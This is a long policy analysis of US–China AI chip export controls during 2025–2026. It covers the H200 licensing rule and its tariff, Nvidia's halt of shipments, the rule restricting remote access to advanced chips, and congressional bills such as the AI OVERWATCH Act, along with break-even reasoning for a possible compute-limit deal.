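Both governments complained during a video call on November 6, 2026, just before they renewed the truce. Bessent told Vice Premier He Lifeng that China should carry out its Busan commitments fully and immediately, and raised concerns about recent Chinese actions, which the Treasury did not identify, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Presses China's He Lifeng on Full, Immediate Implementation of Busan Arrangement* (2026). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer raised China's pledges on farm purchases and critical minerals, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends China Tariff Exclusions as Bessent Seeks Busan Results* (2026) reported.

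The farm complaint was partly about a later promise, announced by the White House in May, that China would buy $17 billion a year of agricultural goods other than soybeans. In September Bessent had acknowledged that China was meeting its soybean commitment but accused it of falling short on these other goods, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). China's position was that it was open to buying more if both sides carried out a $60 billion package of tariff cuts, which they had not finalised, according to The Korea Times' *US urged Beijing to implement commitments of Busan trade deal, Treasury says* (2026).

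He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about recent American restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cited measures that Washington had imposed or proposed on technology, outbound investment and biotechnology. Chinese experts quoted in the article urged Washington to honour its commitments and stop using new restrictions as leverage. Song Guoyou of Fudan University was more positive and judged that both sides were keeping their earlier promises.

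China also objected in advance to new tariffs. US courts had struck down tariffs that Trump imposed under an emergency powers law, including some that the two governments had bargained over. His officials planned to replace them using section 301, the provision behind the 2018 tariffs, and China's tariff commission warned that it would adjust its countermeasures if necessary. The administration's attempt to restore the tariffs could therefore reopen the dispute.

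Neither government publicly accused the other of bringing back a suspended measure early. Their complaints concerned slow delivery and new restrictions that the truce did not forbid. BIS had added 26 entities to the Entity List in October 2025, 16 of them in China, and the later suspension of the affiliates rule did not limit BIS's power to add more. The administration also tightened its chip rules in the week Trump travelled to Shenzhen in November 2026. China nevertheless extended its suspension on gallium a few days later. Beijing may have been waiting for January, but the episode suggests that its rare-earth leverage does not automatically protect its access to AI chips.

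### Why companies cannot plan on it

With a two-month extension, companies know what they may buy now, but not what they may buy when a new factory opens. China Briefing's *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026) described the result as "important but short-lived clarity" for businesses. A half-owned subsidiary of a listed Chinese firm can order American equipment today, but it cannot be sure the supplier will be allowed to provide parts in February. An American magnet buyer faces the same uncertainty about Chinese rare earths. Both have reason to stock up and look for other suppliers, which gradually weakens the penalties that help discourage either government from breaking the truce.

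Each deadline also gives both governments a chance to ask for more. After agreeing to the extension in September, Bessent said he was exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". China's commerce ministry welcomed the extra time to evaluate how both sides were carrying out the arrangement, according to CNA's *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). New demands can lead to a better agreement, but they also turn a routine renewal into a negotiation that may fail.

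The number of deadlines matters a great deal for a compute limit. In the original example, chip relief had to last more than 4.5 years for China to gain, which would take more than 27 two-month terms. Suppose each deadline carries a 5% chance that the governments fail to renew. Relief would then last 20 terms on average. With two-month terms that is three years and four months, too short for China to break even, while with one-year terms it is 20 years. This comparison overstates the advantage of longer terms, because more can go wrong in a year than in two months and BIS can end a suspension before its deadline. Still, a government that wanted its relief to last would choose terms longer than two months.

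On December 1, Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) still gave January 10 as the deadline. BIS can extend its stay of the affiliates rule with another short notice, but if it does nothing, the rule takes effect again.

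## H200 sales to China from approval to halt, December 2025–November 2026

US export relief for Nvidia's H200 chip looked more durable than the trade truce because it rested on a published rule with no expiry date. But Chinese buyers received the chips in large numbers for only a few months. In November 2026, less than a year after President Trump announced the sales, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping, although Washington still allowed the sales.

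### The January rule and its conditions

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, and AMD its MI325X, to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to an analysis on the legal site JD Supra. He had met Xi at Busan less than six weeks before, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied him for months. The White House's list of the Busan terms did not include AI chips, and the rule that followed required nothing of the Chinese government, although Reuters described the result as a negotiated agreement between Washington and Beijing.

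The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published that rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), on January 15. It covers chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800, the same as the H100. That is more than three times the level at which a chip needs a licence, so Nvidia still had to apply for each sale, but officials would now review its applications case by case instead of presuming denial. BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year.

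Several of the conditions could cut off sales without any change to the rule. An exporter had to certify that selling to China would not delay any American customer's order for any of the exporter's advanced chips. Read literally, this means a backlog of American orders for Blackwell chips could block H200 exports even if Nvidia had plenty of H200s.

BIS also capped the total processing power of the H200s sent to China and Macau at half of what Nvidia had shipped to American users of the same chip since its launch. If Americans had bought a million H200s, China could buy 500,000. The cap would stop rising once American buyers moved on to newer chips. The rule covered only products already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so Chinese companies could not get later generations under it. If a compute deal granted relief on these terms, its yearly value, *v*, would shrink as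 the rest of the world upgraded.

A Chinese data centre buying the chips also had to screen its customers, keep out military users and describe its physical security. If it planned to rent out the chips, Nvidia had to give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China and seven other places. The data centre needed BIS's permission to pass a model's weights to an undisclosed user. Chinese companies therefore had to disclose their customers to a US agency through Nvidia, which Chinese regulators had already questioned about tracking features in its chips.

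Finally, every shipment had to have samples tested on US soil by an independent American laboratory. BIS can disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason", including by letter to the exporter. The exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory. Because each shipment also needs a laboratory's certificate, BIS could probably delay sales it had already licensed without revoking the licences.

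### How the government collected 25%

The chip manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 for Nvidia in Taiwan. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China would still have faced a presumption of denial, because the new policy applied only to exports from the United States. Nvidia therefore had to bring the chips into the United States, have them tested and send them out again. The US government charged a 25% tariff on import. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff increase came in parallel with the rule and used the same performance thresholds.

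This arrangement had a firmer legal basis than the 15% payment on the H20, which had no regulation behind it. Trump imposed the tariff under section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets a president tax imports on national security grounds. But routing the chips through the United States weakened the government's best defence against the constitutional ban on export taxes, because H200s, unlike H20s shipped from Taiwan, leave from an American port. The government can argue that it is taxing imports rather than exports, while critics can reply that Nvidia imports the chips only to export them.

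### Licences, deliveries and revenue

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Deliveries lagged far behind approvals, partly because Beijing restricted imports.

| Nvidia's financial quarter | Stage of the relief | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025–January 2026 | Trump announces sales and BIS publishes the rule | Nvidia has yet to accept the proposed customer checks |
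| February–April 2026 | Licensing continues | In May, Nvidia still does not know whether China will allow any imports |
| May–July 2026 | Beijing lets some companies buy limited numbers | Deliveries remain negligible in July |
| August–October 25, 2026 | ByteDance and Tencent each receive about 10,000 chips by mid-August | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products |
| From October 26, 2026 | Washington still permits sales | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping and forecasts no sales |

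At the reported price of $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, less than a quarter of the 400,000 that Beijing reportedly approved for three companies in January. The $2.4 billion is about a third of what Nvidia would have earned from the much weaker H20 in one quarter of 2025 without the ban. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the US government would have collected about $600 million, or less if Nvidia declared a lower value at the border.

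On November 17 Colette Kress told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before. The company's forecast for the next quarter included no such shipments, and Reuters reported that it had no current plans for more.

Kress did not explain the halt, and none of the possible reasons is confirmed. Beijing was still withholding approval for large imports, but its restrictions had also applied throughout the quarter in which Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips. If reports that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong were right, Nvidia also had little need to send more.

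The political risk in Washington had also grown. BIS had issued a stricter chip rule the day before Kress spoke. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes predictions of intense congressional oversight of how the administration handled chip diversion. But BIS did not mention the H200 licences when it announced the rule. Nvidia could also have decided it needed the capacity for American customers, whom the January conditions required it to serve first.

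### Tighter rules for Chinese companies abroad

While BIS was letting some H200s into China, it was restricting what Chinese companies could use elsewhere. The January rule kept the presumption of denial for their foreign subsidiaries, so BIS would probably refuse H200s to a ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia even though ByteDance might receive them in Beijing.

On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that suppliers needed a licence to sell advanced chips to such subsidiaries. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) traces exporters' confusion about this to the diffusion rule. Suppliers had needed these licences since November 2023. In January 2025, the diffusion rule moved the requirement for the more powerful chips into a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not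 enforce the diffusion rule, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied. BIS said in the 2026 guidance that it had applied throughout.

BIS called this a clarification, but an exporter that had thought the 2025 announcement allowed more might have been breaking the law for a year. The guidance points companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations. It also lets genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they have, but only "until further notice". On June 4 a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson, asked about the US move to close chip "regulatory loopholes", accused Washington of abusing export controls and urged it to stop discriminating against China, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

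The guidance concerned chips that Chinese companies bought, but they could still rent chips. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. A Malaysian data centre could therefore let a Chinese company train a model on Nvidia chips that BIS would not have allowed the company to import.

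BIS narrowed that opening on November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows the receiving data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The restriction also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The rule applies above a total processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. ByteDance's first delivery of 10,000 H200s would have been about 13 times that threshold if sent to a data centre abroad.

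Data centres cannot easily avoid the threshold by splitting work between sites, because BIS counts sites that share workloads as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster. The restriction also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after receiving its chips, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. Data centres already providing that much computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19) to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

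The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned buyers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS thought these five countries posed a higher risk of chips being diverted. BIS also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, 18 months after promising to, but revived part of the old restriction on different terms.

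The rule is already in force, but the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster objects that BIS made "contestable assertions" about whether earlier data centres serving Chinese companies were legal. If those assertions stand, operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice could face trouble over past business.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Bessent had negotiated the truce, so Beijing cannot easily dismiss the rule as the work of a hostile agency that Trump's negotiators failed to control.

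### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the chip rule took effect. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that Trump had left for Asia on the day BIS released the rule.

In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. The Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, including today's chips and models, so it does not show that the leaders were discussing machines more capable than people.

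In November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article does not define the phrase, which could cover anything from a hotline to limits on training. The clearest commitment was to keep humans involved in military AI decisions, which Bessent described afterwards, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

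The two governments made less progress on trade and chips. China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) found no change in tariffs, although the talks covered a planned package of cuts. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reported that large disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, although both leaders were warm in public and Xi spoke of the need to "manage differences". Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip restrictions to test the truce.

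The reported AI agreements from September and November concern communication, guardrails and military decisions. They do not include a trade of chip relief for a compute limit, though officials may have discussed one in private. The closest thing to a compute limit is the 50% cap in the January rule, which Washington imposed on its own exporters. It restricts how many H200s China can import under the policy, but China can add as many Huawei chips as it can make.

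A safety channel could still help with a later deal. Negotiators would have to settle how to count chips and what an inspector could see, and they could use the channel to start before either leader committed to a limit. Neither the channel nor the guardrails would constrain BIS in the meantime.

### Whether Washington should have approved the sales

Trump said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in a bureau statement that controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. This was the usual argument for keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. The volume cap and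 the priority for American customers were meant to keep China from overtaking the United States with the chips it bought.

Opponents answered that China was short of computing power and the H200 would supply it. Conditions would be hard to enforce inside a Chinese data centre, where American officials have no right to inspect. Tang reported that many lawmakers already thought the controls were too weak and full of loopholes. Some senators wanted Congress to review licences for advanced chips.

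The sales that followed were too small to settle the argument. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million chips, but sales came to about 89,000. That was too few to keep the industry dependent on Nvidia, and it helped Chinese AI much less than opponents had feared. However, the limits came largely from Beijing, and opponents could fairly say that American security should not depend on Chinese protectionism.

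The financial case for the sales looks weakest. Even $600 million for the government would be tiny beside the federal budget, and $2.4 billion in sales is about 6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter of early 2025. Opponents have a stronger argument about each additional chip, because high prices on the mainland show how badly Chinese companies wanted them. Trump's supporters could make a better case if Washington had obtained something in return, such as a compute limit.

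By holding back imports, Beijing weakened the American interests most likely to defend its access to the chips. The case for selling them depends on jobs and revenue that appear only if sales are large, while the case against is just as strong when few are sold.

### When sales stop but the licences remain

Nvidia's halt is not a revocation in any form that US export law provides. Washington can say it kept its promise, because it promised only to let companies sell, and Chinese buyers have no US government decision to challenge.

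Beijing would find it hard to interpret a halt that Nvidia did not explain. Nvidia may have stopped because China would not admit the chips, which would be Beijing's own fault, or because its directors feared Congress or the White House, in which case political pressure would have achieved the same result as a revocation without the publicity. Under a compute deal, China could respond to an unexplained halt by suspending its own limit, and Washington could then accuse it of breaking an agreement that the US government had never violated.

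The halt also adds the risk that the supplier stops selling for its own reasons, which the break-even calculation has so far included only through the value of relief, *v*. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that Washington revokes the licences and a 15% chance that the supplier stops. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one happens in a given year is 23.5%. Relief would then last about 4.3 years on average, slightly less than the 4.5 years China needs in the original example. China could therefore still lose from the deal even if the US government had cut its own risk of reneging to well below the tolerable 22%.

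Having AMD as a second supplier may not reduce this risk much. The January rule also covers AMD's MI325X, but both companies answer to the same US regulators and Congress, so a scare in Washington could halt sales from both. Chinese data centres designed around Nvidia's software also could not switch to AMD quickly.

The halt may also make formal revocation more likely over time. While Nvidia was selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips a quarter, it had a reason to lobby against withdrawing the licences. Its forecast now includes no licensed Hopper sales to China, so BIS could revoke all the licences without reducing Nvidia's forecast revenue.

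## Congress and AI chip exports, 2025–December 2026

Two weeks after Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, congressional leaders agreed to attach three export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. The main one would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, out of China for at least 18 months. During that time, a president could not give Beijing these chips in exchange for a compute limit.

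### Two proposals from 2025

The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other adversaries. Its sponsor, Republican senator Jim Banks, got it into the Senate's version of the 2025 defence bill. Nvidia replied that its foreign sales did not deprive American customers of anything. The company lobbied against the measure with White House support, and the final bill left it out (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat him.

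Senator Jim Banks still got much of what he wanted from the GAIN AI Act. In January 2026 BIS required H200 exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders, an idea his office credits to the act (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). But BIS can drop this requirement by amending its own rule, whereas repealing the act would have taken a vote of Congress.

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. According to Faisal, it would require the Commerce Department to make companies track the locations of their exported AI chips or monitor inventories of them. One way to locate a chip is to time its replies to a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 300 km of the server and cannot be in China.

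The same technique could help inspectors check a compute limit. But Beijing has so far treated tracking as a threat, and Chinese regulators cited American tracking proposals when they summoned Nvidia in July 2025. A tracking law might therefore make Chinese officials even less willing to let in the chips that Washington licenses.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. The bill would require a licence for every sale of an advanced data-centre chip to a company in China, or to a foreign company with a Chinese parent, and would forbid BIS from using a general licence to cover these sales. Chinese buyers could then get only individual licences, which are among the easiest forms of relief to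 withdraw.

The bill defines an advanced chip by several tests, and a chip needs to meet only one:

- a processing score of at least 4,800
- a score of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
- a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100, or a combined total of at least 1,700.

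Nvidia's H20 scores 2,368, just below the bill's processing thresholds. The bill would still cover the chip because its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes a second.

At least 30 days before approving a licence, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application and the buyer's name. It would also have to certify to them that the sale included enforceable safeguards against Chinese military, intelligence and surveillance use, would not reduce the supply of chips to Americans, and would not harm the American lead in installed computing power. Congress could block the sale by joint resolution during those 30 days.

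Six senators, three from each party, introduced their version on April 30, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) keeps the licensing tests but adds a category of "restricted" chips that BIS could not license for China. The category covers chips with a score of at least 21,000, the same ceiling as in the January rule, and chips with a density of at least 21. The H200, which scores about 15,800, is below both thresholds.

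The Senate text is stricter for new products. It would restrict any chip first sold after January 1, 2026 that scores 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H200's score. Nvidia could still design a weaker version of its latest chip for China, as it did with the H800 and H20, but only if that version scored far below the H200. The text would probably rule out the weakened Blackwell that Trump said in August 2025 he might consider.

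| | House text, December 2025 | Senate text, April 2026 | Terms reported in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent or fixed-term ban | None | Scores of 21,000 or more, and many newer chips from 4,800 | Blackwell-class chips |
| End of that ban | Not applicable | The ban section sets no date | After at least 18 months |
| Other advanced chips | Licence after 30 days' notice to Congress | Licence after 30 days' notice, or 60 in summer | Congress has 30 days to block a licence |
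| Existing licences for China | Cancelled | Cancelled | Not public |
| Presidential waiver | None | None in the ban section | Not public |

Both texts would also stop all advanced chip licences for China until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy on AI and chip exports. Neither sets a deadline for the strategy, so a president could shorten the ban by delivering it quickly or extend the ban by leaving it unfinished.

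A president could not waive the Senate ban in exchange for Chinese concessions. Even the Jackson–Vanik amendment let a president waive its penalties if he reported receiving assurances about emigration.

A compute limit might make it easier for BIS to make one of the certifications, that a sale does not harm the American advantage. Without a limit, every chip China imports adds to its computing power and, on a strict reading, reduces the American lead. If China were already at a binding cap, an imported chip would replace a Chinese one and the total would stay the same, so BIS could make that certification truthfully.

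The military certification would be difficult even with a compute limit. Under the Senate text, BIS would have to state that the US government had no information indicating that the buyer supported the Chinese military or intelligence services, even indirectly. The Pentagon has identified Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD as having military ties. Together, the four companies accounted for 272,000 of the chips BIS had approved by May 2026.

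### Why Congress would struggle to block a licence

Congress cannot cancel a licence simply by voting against it. The Supreme Court explained why in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which concerned Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his US visa. An immigration judge allowed him to remain, but the law then let either house of Congress overturn such a decision, and the House did so in 1975.

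The Court ruled 7–2 that the House had acted unconstitutionally. The House's vote was legislation because it changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress. Under Article I of the Constitution, legislation must pass both houses and then go to the president, who can sign or veto it. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that the ruling would doom similar provisions in nearly 200 laws and leave Congress with less control over the powers it delegates.

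An export licence also changes a company's legal rights, so Congress would need a joint resolution to block one. The president who approved the sale could veto the resolution like an ordinary bill, and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him. If every member voted, 34 senators or 146 representatives could sustain the veto.

The House text would give Congress even less time, requiring it to complete the whole process within 30 days. The president can take ten days, not counting Sundays, to consider a resolution. If he used them all and then vetoed it, both houses would have less than three weeks of the 30 days to pass the resolution and override the veto. Fast-track procedures would help the resolution reach a vote, but an override would still need two-thirds of each house.

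FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares the review to the one Congress has applied to arms sales since 1976. Congress has never blocked an arms sale through a resolution of disapproval. It came closest in 1986, when the Senate fell one vote short of overriding Ronald Reagan's veto of a resolution against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override any of the vetoes.

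Notifying Congress could affect a sale even if no vote to block it succeeded. Committees would learn the buyers' names beforehand and could hold hearings, and a supplier might drop the sale to avoid the attention. But the 30-day review is much less dangerous for Beijing than the proposed ban, because opponents would need two-thirds of both houses to stop a licensed sale against a president's wishes, while under a ban a president who wanted to sell would need Congress to change the law.

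### Chipmaking machines and rented computing power

The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing in China of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Faisal reports that negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

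These restrictions would affect the break-even calculation in two ways. If Chinese factories could not get machines or repairs, China would need longer to recover from a broken promise, which raises *k*. In the original example, if recovery took five years instead of three, relief would have to last 7.5 years. But China would also lose less from a compute limit if it could not have made many more chips anyway. If the yearly cost, *c*, also fell from 6 to 5, the required duration would drop to five years. Beijing could reasonably fear the first effect more, because the machines determine what China could do after American relief ended.

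The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department tools to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). BIS's November rule affects such rentals only by controlling the chips that go into the data centre. The act would let BIS regulate the rentals themselves, including rentals of chips already in place.

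The act was not among the three bills that leaders agreed to attach in December, but the latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act reportedly includes language on remote access, backed by Senator Dave McCormick.

### The defence bill and the companies' campaign against it

Banks secured a place for the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate's fiscal 2027 defence bill in July 2026. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) quotes him as saying that the act would "reinforce President Trump's policy". It would extend the existing ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months and write the January rule's conditions for weaker chips into law. The act began as a Republican chairman's response to Trump's H200 decision, but in this form it would largely confirm that decision.

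Reports the same week said senators would also include the Chip Security and MATCH Acts. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The two houses still had to agree on a single text.

Nvidia and AMD used the delay to lobby the administration. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the companies wanted the administration to get the chip provisions removed or weakened. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic sponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act, warned that the companies' profits might override national security. By contrast, Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to protect American technology without harming the chip industry.

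The companies had won a similar contest a year earlier. This time a scandal weakened Nvidia just as Congress was finishing the bill.

### The Nvidia scandal

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after reports that he had been romantically involved with Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore company Megaspeed. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. They also suspect Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips, and BIS later put the company on the Entity List.

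On November 12 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress was developing a consensus on limiting chip exports to China and that he favoured limits. Members of both parties wanted tougher rules and criticised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Caputo and Curi (2026) had reported in *Scoop* on November 11 that Trump had approved new curbs on Nvidia three times while Lutnick stalled them.

A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee published details of BIS's licensing. By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) notes that approved sales aren't necessarily completed. Nvidia's reported revenue suggests it had sold only about 89,000 of its chips by late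 October. BIS responded that it had been open with Congress about its approvals and refusals.

The size of the approvals gave opponents a strong argument, even though Beijing had kept most of the chips out. As a result, China's import restrictions did little to protect its buyers from a political reaction in Washington.

Huang was chief executive in December, although reports conflict on this. Nvidia reinstated him as president and chief executive on November 23, less than two weeks after he resigned, according to ABC News' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). The board's vote was unanimous, and *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it relied on US government input that he posed no security risk. Colette Kress had therefore led the company only briefly when she announced the H200 halt. Lawmakers of both parties still called for tighter limits after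 Huang's return, although Trump had vouched for him, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

### The December agreement

On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts in the defense bill. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the deal needed.

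Huang testified before Scott's committee the same day and acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks challenged him over Nvidia's earlier lobbying, asking, "now you're saying you're for it?" Three days earlier, Nvidia had said it would require companies that rent out its chips abroad to install software that can track the chips for US government audits. Nvidia had done more than any other company to defeat the GAIN AI Act, but it now seemed to have stopped fighting.

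Nvidia would naturally defend a deal with Beijing, but in December 2026 it was in a poor position to do so, which affects how long any relief might last.

As of December 4, Congress had not published the combined defence bill, and neither house had voted on it. The reported terms could still change. It is unclear how Congress would use its 30 days to block licences for weaker chips. The House text provides for a joint resolution, while the licensing section of the April Senate text requires notice but creates no special vote. Under *Chadha*, Congress cannot block a licence by itself, whatever the final wording.

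The White House had taken no public position on the package by December 3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest on November 20, when he said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no more were needed for older Nvidia chips. His remark is consistent with a ban on Blackwell chips, which the administration was not allowing companies to sell to China anyway, but harder to reconcile with cancelling H200 licences or giving Congress a new chance to block them.

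Trump would have to reject the whole defence bill to stop the chip provisions. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?*, 2026) that Trump would have to sign it because he wanted more defence spending and money for the war in Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, whose advocacy group works on AI security, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. His estimate leaves more room for bargaining than the December 3 agreement might suggest.

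West may be too confident that Trump will sign the bill. Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, during his first term, and Congress overrode him nine days later. A veto over chips would probably fail too if the bill passed by its usual wide margin. The bill is in greater danger of running out of time, because the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires.

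### What a president could still offer Beijing

If Trump signed the bill in late December 2026, an 18-month ban would last until late June 2028. He would then have less than seven months left in office to license Blackwell-class chips. He could promise them to Beijing before the ban ended, as a later stage of a compute deal, but Congress could extend the ban and stop him from delivering. Nixon's promise of lower tariffs also depended on Congress.

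The delay could lengthen the time that relief must last for China to break even. Suppose that H200-class chips are worth 7 a year to China, Blackwell-class chips add another 3, and a compute limit takes away 6. China would then gain only 1 a year until the ban ended and 4 a year afterwards. Relief would have to last about 5.6 years for China to break even, compared with 4.5 without the delay. If Congress renewed the ban once for another 18 months, relief would have to last about 6.8 years. If the ban became permanent, it would have to last 18.

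By mid-2028 Blackwell would also be an old design and worth less to China. Under a deal negotiated around today's chips, China might not receive them until American companies had switched to newer ones.

The ban could help American negotiators in one respect. As in Putnam's two-level game, they could truthfully tell Beijing that H200s were the most they could offer before 2028. This works only if H200s are enough to make the deal worthwhile for China, and Beijing's reluctance to import them suggests they may not be.

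A statute could also make a smaller offer more believable. Beijing cannot know what would qualify a Chinese company for chips next year, because BIS can rewrite its conditions at short notice. The AI OVERWATCH Act would fix some of those conditions in law. Under the April text, BIS could not change the technical thresholds until two years after the administration delivered its strategy. Licences that survived the 30-day review would also have gained a little political protection, since members of Congress would have had a chance to object and would find it harder to claim later that a president had acted without their knowledge.

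As drafted, though, the act would restrain a president who wants to allow chip sales far more than one who wants to stop them. The act lists what BIS must certify before approving a licence but never requires BIS to approve one. Its licensing sections do not limit BIS's power to revoke a licence without notice. Both introduced versions would also cancel every existing licence to export advanced chips to Chinese companies on enactment, including licences whose holders had met every condition.

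The statute would add much credibility to a US promise only if Congress specified what China could do to earn the chips and restricted the grounds for taking them away. A clause that lifted the Blackwell ban once inspectors had verified a Chinese compute limit, for example, would give Beijing a definite goal. The reported terms include no such clause. The lawmakers who wrote the bills wanted to keep the chips from China, not trade them for concessions.

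Beijing objected when the three bills first entered the Senate's defence bill. In July, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, acknowledged that the NDAA was a domestic matter but said Beijing would "firmly reject" negative content about China (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). He warned of damage to supply chains and told the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies", but did not threaten a specific response.

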